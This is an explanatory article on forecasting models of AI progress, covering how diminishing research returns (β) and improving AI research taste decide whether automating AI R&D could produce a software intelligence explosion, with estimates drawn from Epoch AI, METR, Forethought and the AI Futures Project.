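# Diminishing research returns versus improving research taste in models of AI progress

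## The feedback loop and the two forces that decide its speed

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Models of AI progress use equations to forecast how fast AI will improve as those systems take over more of the research. The equations describe a feedback loop in which research produces better AI, which then does more research. Whether the loop speeds up depends on two forces. Each improvement tends to take more work to find than the last, because researchers pick the easy ones first. But better AI puts more work into the search, and perhaps judges better where to look. If the work going into research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, even with no new computer hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress.

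Only a few organisations build such models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its AI Futures Model to date the milestones on the way to superintelligence. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, wanted a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to its assumptions. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The research institute Epoch AI built GATE, which links AI progress to the wider economy. Forethought, a research organisation, and GovAI, a centre for AI governance, are mainly concerned with policy. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI work by regulating hardware, and that rapid software progress could quickly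 make such rules outdated. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, Winter and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare before it began.

### Coding skill and research taste

A researcher at a leading AI company starts with an idea for improving a model, such as changing the network's structure or using a new kind of training data. Someone writes the code to test it, usually on a model much smaller than the ones the company sells. The test runs on the company's chips. The researcher reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, test it at a larger size, or include it in the next big training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar process and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

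The chips are a large part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power (compute) for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Although these figures cover only one company in one year, they show why the models of AI progress count experiment compute, which is used to try out ideas, separately from the compute that trains the final model or runs AI workers. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor for progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

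AI has taken over much of the middle of this process. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In April 2026 the average speedup was about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Deciding what to try has changed much less. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what the company's coding agents write.

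The AI Futures Model therefore distinguishes throughout between research taste and the coding skill needed to build and run experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

Suppose a team has a new network design and wants to know whether it will beat the old one at full size. In a badly chosen experiment, the team trains each design once, at a single small size, gets nearly level scores, and shelves the idea. Even if the code is flawless, the result is weak evidence about full size, because some designs only do better when they are large. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. In a well-chosen experiment, the team trains both designs at four or five small sizes and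 plots the gap between them. If the gap widens with size, the team has a reason to run a bigger test. The second experiment needs almost the same code and somewhat more compute, but it gives the team evidence about how the designs will compare at full size.

The AI Futures Model has separate milestones for coding and research taste. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher in taste, at which point AI research no longer needs people.

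Some draw this line less sharply. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR model, leaves taste out of the model and sees early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models already do well. If so, taste matters less than the AI Futures Project supposes. But somebody still has to choose what to scale up, and wrong choices waste computing power. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

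### The quantities in the models

Software efficiency, or S, is how much capability the methods of the day get from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means S rose 44-fold on that task.

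Effective compute (E) is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S). A company that trains with three times the compute and methods four times as efficient raises E twelvefold. The AI Futures Model uses E as its only measure of AI capability. When the hardware is fixed, E rises in proportion to S.

This measure is convenient but rough. Some software work reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, and some creates a new ability. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation. It is hard to say how large a reduction in compute that change was equivalent to. Chan and colleagues find it frustrating that nobody knows how a single measure should weigh the two kinds of progress against each other, but they set the problem aside, as most modellers do.

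Experiment throughput is how much experimentation a project completes with its coding labour and experiment compute. If the coders become twice as fast but the number of chips stays the same, throughput less than doubles, because finished code has to wait for available chips.

Research effort (RE) is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste, which scales the value of each experiment. A team that runs 100 experiments a month with average taste puts in the same research effort as a team that runs 50 with twice the taste. A project can therefore raise its research effort by improving its taste, without adding chips.

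### The law of motion

The link from research effort to better software comes from economics. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce would make an economy grow faster for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies did not fit, and proposed a modified version. Modellers of AI progress have borrowed it, with software efficiency in place of the economy's stock of ideas:

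dS/dt = S^(1−β) × RE

In words, the rate at which software efficiency rises equals its current level, raised to the power 1−β, times research effort. The left side, dS/dt, is the absolute gain, measured in units of S added per year. This gain is proportional to research effort, RE, so doubling the effort doubles the gain at that moment. The middle term, S^(1−β), is the effect of past progress on present work, and the difficulty exponent, β, determines this effect.

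When β is 0, the middle term is S, so gains are proportional to what researchers have already achieved, and constant effort yields constant percentage growth. When β is 1, the term equals 1 at any level of S, so constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year and percentage growth falls. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. Economists often write the exponent as φ instead of 1−β, and Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he has used both in his own papers.

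Dividing both sides by S gives the more useful form:

growth rate of S = RE × S^(−β)

Each time S doubles, the effort needed for the next 1% improvement is multiplied by 2^β. The effort doubles if β is 1 and rises by about 41% if β is 0.5.

Jones's own version has one more exponent, λ, on the number of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains λ as a "stepping-on-toes effect", in which doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles their output because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. β measures what Ord calls fishing out, where later ideas are harder to find. The AI Futures Model accounts for the stepping-on-toes effect earlier, when calculating experiment throughput, so RE appears above with no exponent.

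Theories of this type are called semi-endogenous growth theories. Growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, which is set outside the model. If research effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at n/β. If effort stops growing, that rate falls toward zero.

### Why a one-off boost fades

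The dying away is easy to derive. Hold RE constant and multiply both sides of the law by β × S^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of S^β, and the right side becomes β × RE, which is a constant. Therefore

S^β = (starting value of S^β) + β × RE × t

and S^β rises in a straight line. S itself never stops rising, but its percentage growth keeps falling. Take β as 1 and suppose that software efficiency doubles in the first year. The next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

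Suppose the project doubles its research effort once and holds it there. The growth rate immediately doubles, and S^β rises twice as fast. But the project also reaches the harder problems sooner, so the growth rate falls back to its pre-boost value by the time S^β has doubled, which takes six months in the example. S remains higher than it would otherwise have been, by a factor that approaches 2^(1/β). Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

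How long the boost lasts depends heavily on β. Jones calculated this for an economy whose research workforce keeps growing, so that growth falls back to a steady rate instead of to zero. He set the steady rate at 1% and started growth at 2%, which is what a one-off doubling of effort would produce. Half of the excess growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, roughly his figure for the US economy as a whole, and after 203 years if β is 0.2, his figure for the density of computer chips. This half-life is shorter when the steady growth rate is higher, and software improves far faster than economies do. If β is 1 and the steady rate is the fivefold yearly growth that METR assumes for January 2026, Jones's formula gives a half-life of about three months.

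Forecasters often express AI's help as AI R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI help than without it. The model that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027* implicitly treated a permanent uplift of 2 as permanently doubling the growth rate of software efficiency, which is true under Jones's law only if β = 0. The group corrected this mistake in the AI Futures Model, and the correction is one reason its forecast for the automation of coding moved later.

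### When effort grows with the software

For progress to keep accelerating, the uplift itself has to keep growing, and here AI differs from a single round of hiring. Each gain in software efficiency improves the AI that does the research, so research effort rises along with S. The simplest way to write this is

RE ∝ S^ε

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and ε says how strongly effort responds: each doubling of S multiplies effort by 2^ε. Putting this into the law gives

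growth rate of S ∝ S^(ε−β)

As software improves, its efficiency grows at an increasing percentage rate if ε is greater than β, a decreasing rate if ε is smaller, and a constant rate if they are equal. Each doubling takes 2^(β−ε) times as long as the one before, so modest differences between β and ε compound quickly. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| ε | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
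|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (effort constant) | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

The groups disagree about where ε comes from. Chan and colleagues treat better software as a larger workforce. If AI takes half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour rises in proportion to software efficiency and ε equals Jones's λ. Ord gives the same argument and says it describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project emphasises research taste, which improves as effective compute rises. It calls the case where taste alone raises ε above β a "taste-only singularity".

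The power law S^ε is an assumption, chosen largely because it is easy to work with. Taken literally, it sends S to infinity at a finite date whenever ε is above β. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and shows that other formulas with nearly the same shape give growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. It is safer to treat ε as describing some stretch of progress, and to expect it to change.

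Software efficiency can keep growing even when the feedback loop falls short of the threshold. If compute and staff grow for reasons outside the loop, and this alone raises research effort at a rate n, software efficiency settles at a constant growth rate of n/(β−ε), compared with n/β without the feedback. With β at 1 and ε at 0.5, the loop doubles the long-run growth rate. METR's model by design rules out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs themselves grow that fast, yet in most of its simulations AI efficiency still rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035.

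The rest of the work is estimating β and ε. Whether progress accelerates depends only on the gap between them, so an error of a few tenths in either can change the forecast from shrinking doubling times to lengthening ones.

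## Estimating how fast improvements become harder to find

Modellers can't observe the difficulty exponent, β, directly, so they infer it from past data. They estimate how fast software improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew, then divide one growth rate by the other. It is hard to choose which data to use, and some reasonable choices imply that progress will accelerate while others imply that it will slow.

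### One growth rate divided by another

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate for some years, research effort must be growing just fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty. Under the law of motion, that means effort doubles β times for every doubling of S:

β = doublings of research effort per year ÷ doublings of software efficiency per year

Most authors report the inverse, r, the returns to research. It counts how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input:

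r = 1/β = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research input

Yearly input can be used in place of cumulative input here because when a quantity grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of its running total approaches that same rate.

When researchers measure input by counting people, their r is λ/β, because it also includes the stepping-on-toes effect. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that when input and output both grow steadily, historical data can identify this ratio but not λ or β separately. They call dividing output growth by input growth the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates.

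If AI does all the research and its workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. This ignores any shortage of computing power for experiments, which matters a great deal.

### Computer chips and the American economy

The best-known use of the method is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020). Its most famous case is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over those roughly 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so r is about 5 and β is about 0.2.

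Chips therefore became much harder to improve, but the returns to research on them were still high. Both can be true because improvements count as "harder to find" whenever β is above zero. Davidson got similar results for the price of computing. Forethought cites Davidson's estimates that r was about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be too high.

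The estimate for the economy as a whole is very different. Economists measure its technology by total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. US total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different calculation and got a β of about 3.1, or an r of about 0.32.

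The research figure is national investment in intellectual property divided by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, which converts dollars into a rough number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues tested how well that number explains productivity. The two series rise almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, meaning that the measured research had no effect on productivity. They argue that anyone who accepts an r of about 0.3 has assumed from the start that this input drives productivity, though they do not conclude that research is useless. They extend the criticism to the other fields in the study.

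AI modellers make the same assumption with shorter and noisier records.

### The estimates for AI software

For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into savings in computing time, counting every 99 points on the Elo rating scale as a doubling of efficiency. They estimate that r is about 0.83. Progress jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, and a single jump like that can shift an estimate based on one program.

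Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), working with Epoch AI, estimated r to be 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. They used the number of research papers in each field as the input and published rates of efficiency improvement as the output. Because they had only an average rate of progress for each field, they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares growth in research output with growth in research input. Tadepalli measures output by the fall in inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model) needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, this compute fell about 3.2-fold a year. Because that figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three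 estimates based on training, which lowers the estimate to 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli measures input by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT.

The next step is to turn both figures into doublings by taking logarithms to base 2:

- software efficiency: log₂ 2.51 = 1.33 doublings a year
- staff: log₂ 2.36 = 1.24 doublings a year
- r = 1.33 ÷ 1.24 = 1.07, and β = 1 ÷ 1.07 = 0.93

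Each doubling of cumulative research makes the software about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to maintain the pace of progress. Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which allows for anything from progress quickly fizzling out to progress rapidly accelerating.

Eth and Davidson gathered estimates of r from a wider range of software, including 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They also made a very rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing the typical algorithm's 28% annual improvement on large problems by the growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They then raised their figures by up to a factor of two to account for improvements made after the main training run, and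 perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4.

| Source | Software | Central r | Range | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
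| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Forethought | Several kinds | none given | 1–4 | 0.25–1 |

Forethought's range is a judgement, while the ranges for chess and for Ho and Whitfill's two fields are statistical and don't include uncertainty about whether the researchers measured the right thing.

The figure of 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden depends on a series of judgements. Davidson started from 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it, because more efficient training also produces a more capable model. He then raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, and lowered it to 3 to account for slower growth in experiment compute. He cut it again to 1.7, arguing that researchers have been picking easy improvements at each new scale of hardware and would run out of them if the hardware stopped growing. Finally,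 he reduced it to 1.2 because returns worsen as software nears its physical limits. Someone who accepted the upward adjustments and doubted the downward ones would expect an explosion.

### What the measured progress contains

Software progress, the numerator, is less certain than the denominator. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI found estimates for language models whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some estimates come from plotting how the compute needed to train models of similar ability fell over time. These can be very inaccurate when the plot includes only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold improvement a year. The other approach fits a statistical model to many systems, but it usually has to assume that every company has equally good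 methods at any given date, which is clearly false.

Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. With staff growing at Tadepalli's rate, a tenfold yearly fall gives an r of 2.7, and the ends of the interval give 0.8 and 4.5.

Epoch AI says that earlier estimates of r assumed threefold progress, and that correcting this to tenfold should raise them several-fold. But the correction should only roughly double r, because tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings and threefold growth is 1.6. Progress may also have sped up recently, as companies put more work into training models to reason, and a fast recent rate is a poor guide to r if the research input comes from slower years.

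If methods do become ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models' algorithms do not look that different. Epoch AI offers two explanations, both of which change what r means.

Better data is one source of measured efficiency gains. Developers used to train on raw text from the web and now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and buy material made for particular tasks. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. A smaller model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Studies usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so they record a huge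 efficiency gain.

If data explains much of the progress, research input should include the people who write, collect and filter it, along with what companies pay for it. Head counts at AI companies miss most of these people. If that outside effort grew faster than company staff, the usual estimates of r are too high. Epoch AI thinks AI researchers might be able to keep producing such gains by themselves, for instance by building better practice environments for models, but nobody has measured how much progress that would produce.

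The other explanation is that some methods help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers favoured before it. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of large models, gives a total gain from the newer methods of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

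This complicates every estimate in the table. A company that adopted the transformer and then did no new research, but kept buying more chips, would still record rising software efficiency every year. The division counts those gains as the work of researchers. For example, suppose measured progress is threefold a year and half of the doublings come from old ideas working better at larger scales. With Tadepalli's staff growth, removing that half lowers r from 1.28 to 0.64. Those gains would also end if hardware stopped growing, as in a software intelligence explosion.

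There is little evidence for the size of this effect. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to 10^18 operations and extrapolated five orders of magnitude further, to 10^23. At that scale, their method implies progress of only about 2.2-fold a year, well short of tenfold. Abilities also improved over the year before Epoch AI's review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale does. Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than it did before the review, but does not rule it out.

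Training efficiency may also be the wrong quantity to measure. The feedback loop requires more or better AI researchers, and inference efficiency determines how many of them a given set of chips can run. Chan and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for inference efficiency. Tadepalli's later calculation is a partial exception because it relies mainly on inference.

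### What counts as research input

Staff numbers are a popular measure of research effort because outsiders can find them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cover all employees, so hiring salespeople raises the count without increasing research. If the number of researchers has grown more slowly than total staff, r is higher than the usual estimate. It is also higher if companies have had to hire less able people as they expanded.

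Ideas also travel between fields and organisations. Transformers rely on residual connections, a way of letting information skip past layers of a network, which came from work on image recognition. A count of language papers leaves that work out, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose results OpenAI used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth of input and raise r. It is hard to estimate by how much, because most papers on image recognition contributed nothing to language models and no one has a good way of telling which ones did. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow measure of input generally grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing.

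Computing power is a bigger omission. AI companies have bought chips for experiments even faster than they have hired people, so a calculation that uses only staff wrongly attributes to them the progress that the chips made possible. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate using OpenAI's figures from after the launch of ChatGPT, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted the two by their shares of the research budget, about two-thirds for compute and one-third for people, reasoning that a company in a competitive market spends on each in proportion to what it contributes. Cunningham and colleagues recommend the same kind of weighted average, with a separate term for the compute used to run AI researchers, but they found no public data for that term.

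Compute doubled 1.88 times a year and staff 1.23 times, for a weighted average of 1.66 doublings. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software improved threefold a year, or 1.59 doublings. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of about 0.95. Using staff growth alone would give an r of 1.29.

This lowers r somewhat, but the threefold cut comes from a further step. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, research input is proportional to labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3), and doubling labour alone multiplies input by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Each doubling of labour then counts as a third of a doubling of input, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their values of r by three. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for image recognition from 1.26 to 0.42. All the central estimates fall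 below 1, although the top of the range for language models is 1.07.

The next table applies each treatment to the range of software progress that Epoch AI considers plausible. The first column of results uses Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, and the other two use Ho and Whitfill's inputs.

| Software progress per year | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | Return on labour with compute fixed |
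|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.13 |

With compute fixed, only the most extreme rate of progress exceeds the threshold. So the case for an explosion driven by more AI workers depends less on the exact value of r than on whether the reduction for fixed compute is right.

Forethought had allowed for the same problem before Ho and Whitfill wrote, but made a smaller adjustment. It roughly halved its best guess, from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, to account for hardware being held constant. Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments of a given quality every year. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less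 than a thousandth of its compute.

Davidson also questions how fast experiment compute really grew. The most informative experiments may be those close in size to the leading models, which grew about as fast as the supply of research chips. On that view, a company could run hardly any more of these experiments each year, and the extra chips contributed little. If useful compute did not grow at all, the weighted input grew only a third as fast as staff. This triples r, which exactly cancels the threefold cut and returns the return on labour to 1.29. Davidson accepts that this assumption may go too far, since small experiments can stay useful as the leading models grow.

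The formula with exponents of one-third and two-thirds somewhat favours acceleration, however, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiment compute. If labour can do so only up to a point, fixed hardware eventually stops the acceleration, whatever the value of r.

The cut applies less widely in models built around research taste, because taste lies outside the formula that combines labour and compute. In the example above, doubling the number of AI workers raises research effort by only 26%, while doubling their taste raises it by 100%. Ho and Whitfill's argument is therefore strong against an explosion that relies on more workers, but much weaker against one that relies on better taste.

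### Matching β to the taste exponent

A modeller tests for a taste-only singularity by comparing β with the taste exponent, m, which is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The comparison works only if both numbers refer to the same kind of research effort.

This is easy to get wrong because most published values of β come from counting people. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, dividing staff growth by software progress gives a β of 1.23 ÷ 1.59, or 0.77. Dividing the combined growth of staff and compute by software progress gives 1.66 ÷ 1.59, or 1.05. If m is 0.9, improving taste outweighs diminishing returns with the first β, and each doubling of software takes about 9% less time than the one before. With the second, each doubling takes about 11% more time.

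The AI Futures Model needs a β that measures how much research effort, including taste, a further improvement requires. A β fitted to headcount is too low when compute has been growing faster than staff. If researchers' taste also improved over the same years, effort grew even faster and the correct β is higher still. The stepping-on-toes effect lowers the correct β, because it slowed the growth of throughput. A modeller who wants to use a published r has to recalculate the growth of research effort from the model's own formula for throughput and then redo the division.

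The estimates of β and m must also use the same measure of software progress. If S grew tenfold a year rather than threefold, β is about half as large. But any past gain in taste was then spread over more doublings of effective compute, so m is lower too. A modeller who updates only one of the two can make an acceleration appear or disappear just because the estimates are inconsistent.

### What the AI 2027 model left out

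In its *AI 2027* work, the AI Futures Project set β to zero without noticing in the part of the model that forecast when coding would be automated, so that part omitted rising difficulty. The part that covered later progress did include diminishing returns.

The size of the error depends on how long the uplift lasts. Suppose human researchers alone would double software efficiency every year, with β at 1 and their effort growing fast enough to sustain that rate. Over three years, efficiency would rise 8-fold. If AI doubled research effort from the first day, it would rise 15-fold. A model that doubles the growth rate instead would predict a 64-fold rise. The gap widens every year because, at this β, permanently doubling research effort can never yield more than one extra doubling of efficiency.

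With typical settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted an AI coder better than the best human coders in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, as published at the end of 2025, put the same milestone about five years later, in December 2031. The difference is a little over three years if the new model is compared with a version of the old one in which coding ability grew more slowly. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to AI speeding up research less before the milestone. This has two causes: improvements become harder to find, and the new model assigns less uplift to the AI systems that come before full automation of coding. About half of that reduction in uplift came from fixing a separate bug.

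The remaining three years came from changes unrelated to β. New estimates of other settings, mostly about how fast coding ability is progressing, added about a year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about another year, as did counting experiment compute as an input, which the old model left out. The group has not published a separate figure for rising difficulty, so correcting it moved the forecast later by an unknown part of two years.

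## Estimating what better research judgement is worth per experiment

To compare β with the taste exponent, m, a modeller has to quantify research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) requires estimates of how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, and of how quickly AI moves up that scale. The first estimate comes mainly from asking a few researchers. Since then, one experiment has measured part of the value of better judgement.

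### A scale for taste

In the AI Futures Model, the median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of a thousand, has a taste of 3.7, so 100 experiments that this person chooses and interprets bring as much progress as 370 of the median researcher's. The model places everyone else by assuming that taste is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. If z is the number of standard deviations a researcher is above the median, every extra unit of z multiplies taste by the same factor. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations up, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53:

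taste = 3.7^(z/3.1) ≈ 1.53^z

A researcher one standard deviation above the median, ahead of 84% of colleagues, has 1.53 times the median researcher's taste. At two standard deviations the multiple is 2.3, and taste doubles about every 1.6 standard deviations.

The model puts AI on the same scale. If AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute, m is that number multiplied by log₂ 1.53 ≈ 0.61. Because m depends on the logarithm of the median-to-top multiplier, it changes by a smaller percentage than the multiplier does. Replacing 3.7 with 4 raises m by 6%, and replacing it with 6 raises m by 37%.

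### Where 3.7 comes from

No one has observed the effect of replacing a company's median researchers with copies of its best one, so the AI Futures Project asked researchers to estimate it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report surveying friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By their paraphrase, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of the eight replies was 6.25, compared with the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected.

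The 6.25 figure includes better coding. The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25, which is closest to what the AI Futures Model needs.

Converting 3.25 to a value for the 99.9th percentile requires guessing how many people the respondents had in mind. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. An answer of 3.25 therefore implies a taste of about 4.3 at the 99.9th percentile if "the best" meant the best of 100, or 3.1 if it meant the best of 1,000. The model's 3.7 is about midway between these values.

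The AI Futures Project also uses a survey with 12 respondents to check the assumption that taste is lognormal. Respondents estimated the gap between the median and the top, and between the 90th percentile and the top. If taste is lognormal, a standard deviation should be worth the same amount in both ranges, so the ratio of the two values should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 assuming a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100.

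That agrees with the assumption but is a weak test of it. If each standard deviation instead added a fixed 0.87 to the taste score, the top researcher would be 1.75 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, compared with 2.2 times on the lognormal scale. Estimates from twelve people about a hypothetical company can't reliably distinguish 1.75 from 2.2.

People also tend to overestimate each cause when they consider causes separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe another survey, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much a huge supply of AI labour would speed up progress. Their direct answers averaged about 5-fold. When they estimated the separate contributions, such as better debugging and better prioritising, those estimates multiplied to about 14-fold. An answer of 3.25 for taste alone may be too high for the same reason, and that error would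 carry through the AI Futures Model, which multiplies taste by everything else.

That survey was a set of interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*. The same researchers considered whether abundant AI labour could make every experiment as informative and efficient as today's best, and some expected such improvements in design and implementation to have only a small effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the very high pay of top researchers as evidence for a wide gap. But companies may also pay for coding skill, for knowledge of a rival's methods, or to keep someone away from a competitor.

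In August 2026, Lifland raised his central estimate from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo kept his at 4, and a third member of the group chose 4.35. Lifland and the third member both drew on an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, so outsiders could not check their reasoning. Raising the estimate from 3.7 to 4 increases the value of a standard deviation from 1.53 to 1.56 and, if nothing else changes, increases m by 6%. Raising it to 4.35 increases the value of a standard deviation to 1.61 and m by 12%.

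### Which company to compare with an all-top one

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used their survey to estimate what AI researchers as good as the best human would add to a real company. They judged that a real company, which already has some excellent people, is halfway, in multiplicative terms, between a company of all median researchers and one of all top researchers. The remaining gain is therefore the square root of the 6.25-fold gap between them, or 2.5.

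A forum exchange under Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows how easily a modeller can pick the wrong number. The paper treats smarter AI researchers as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. When a reader asked about this, Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter researchers. He then checked his own parameters, which implied that ten times as much effective compute makes researchers' progress four times as fast. To check them, he combined the 2.5 with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, and got only 1.5.

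Another commenter objected that Davidson should have used 6.25. Once AI does all the research, every worker can be a copy of the same system, so an upgrade from median to top skill turns an all-median workforce into an all-top one, and today's mixed workforce is irrelevant. Davidson accepted the correction, and the result rose to 2.2. Since 6.25 is 2.5 squared, comparing with the wrong company halves the estimated returns to skill on a logarithmic scale, and would also halve m.

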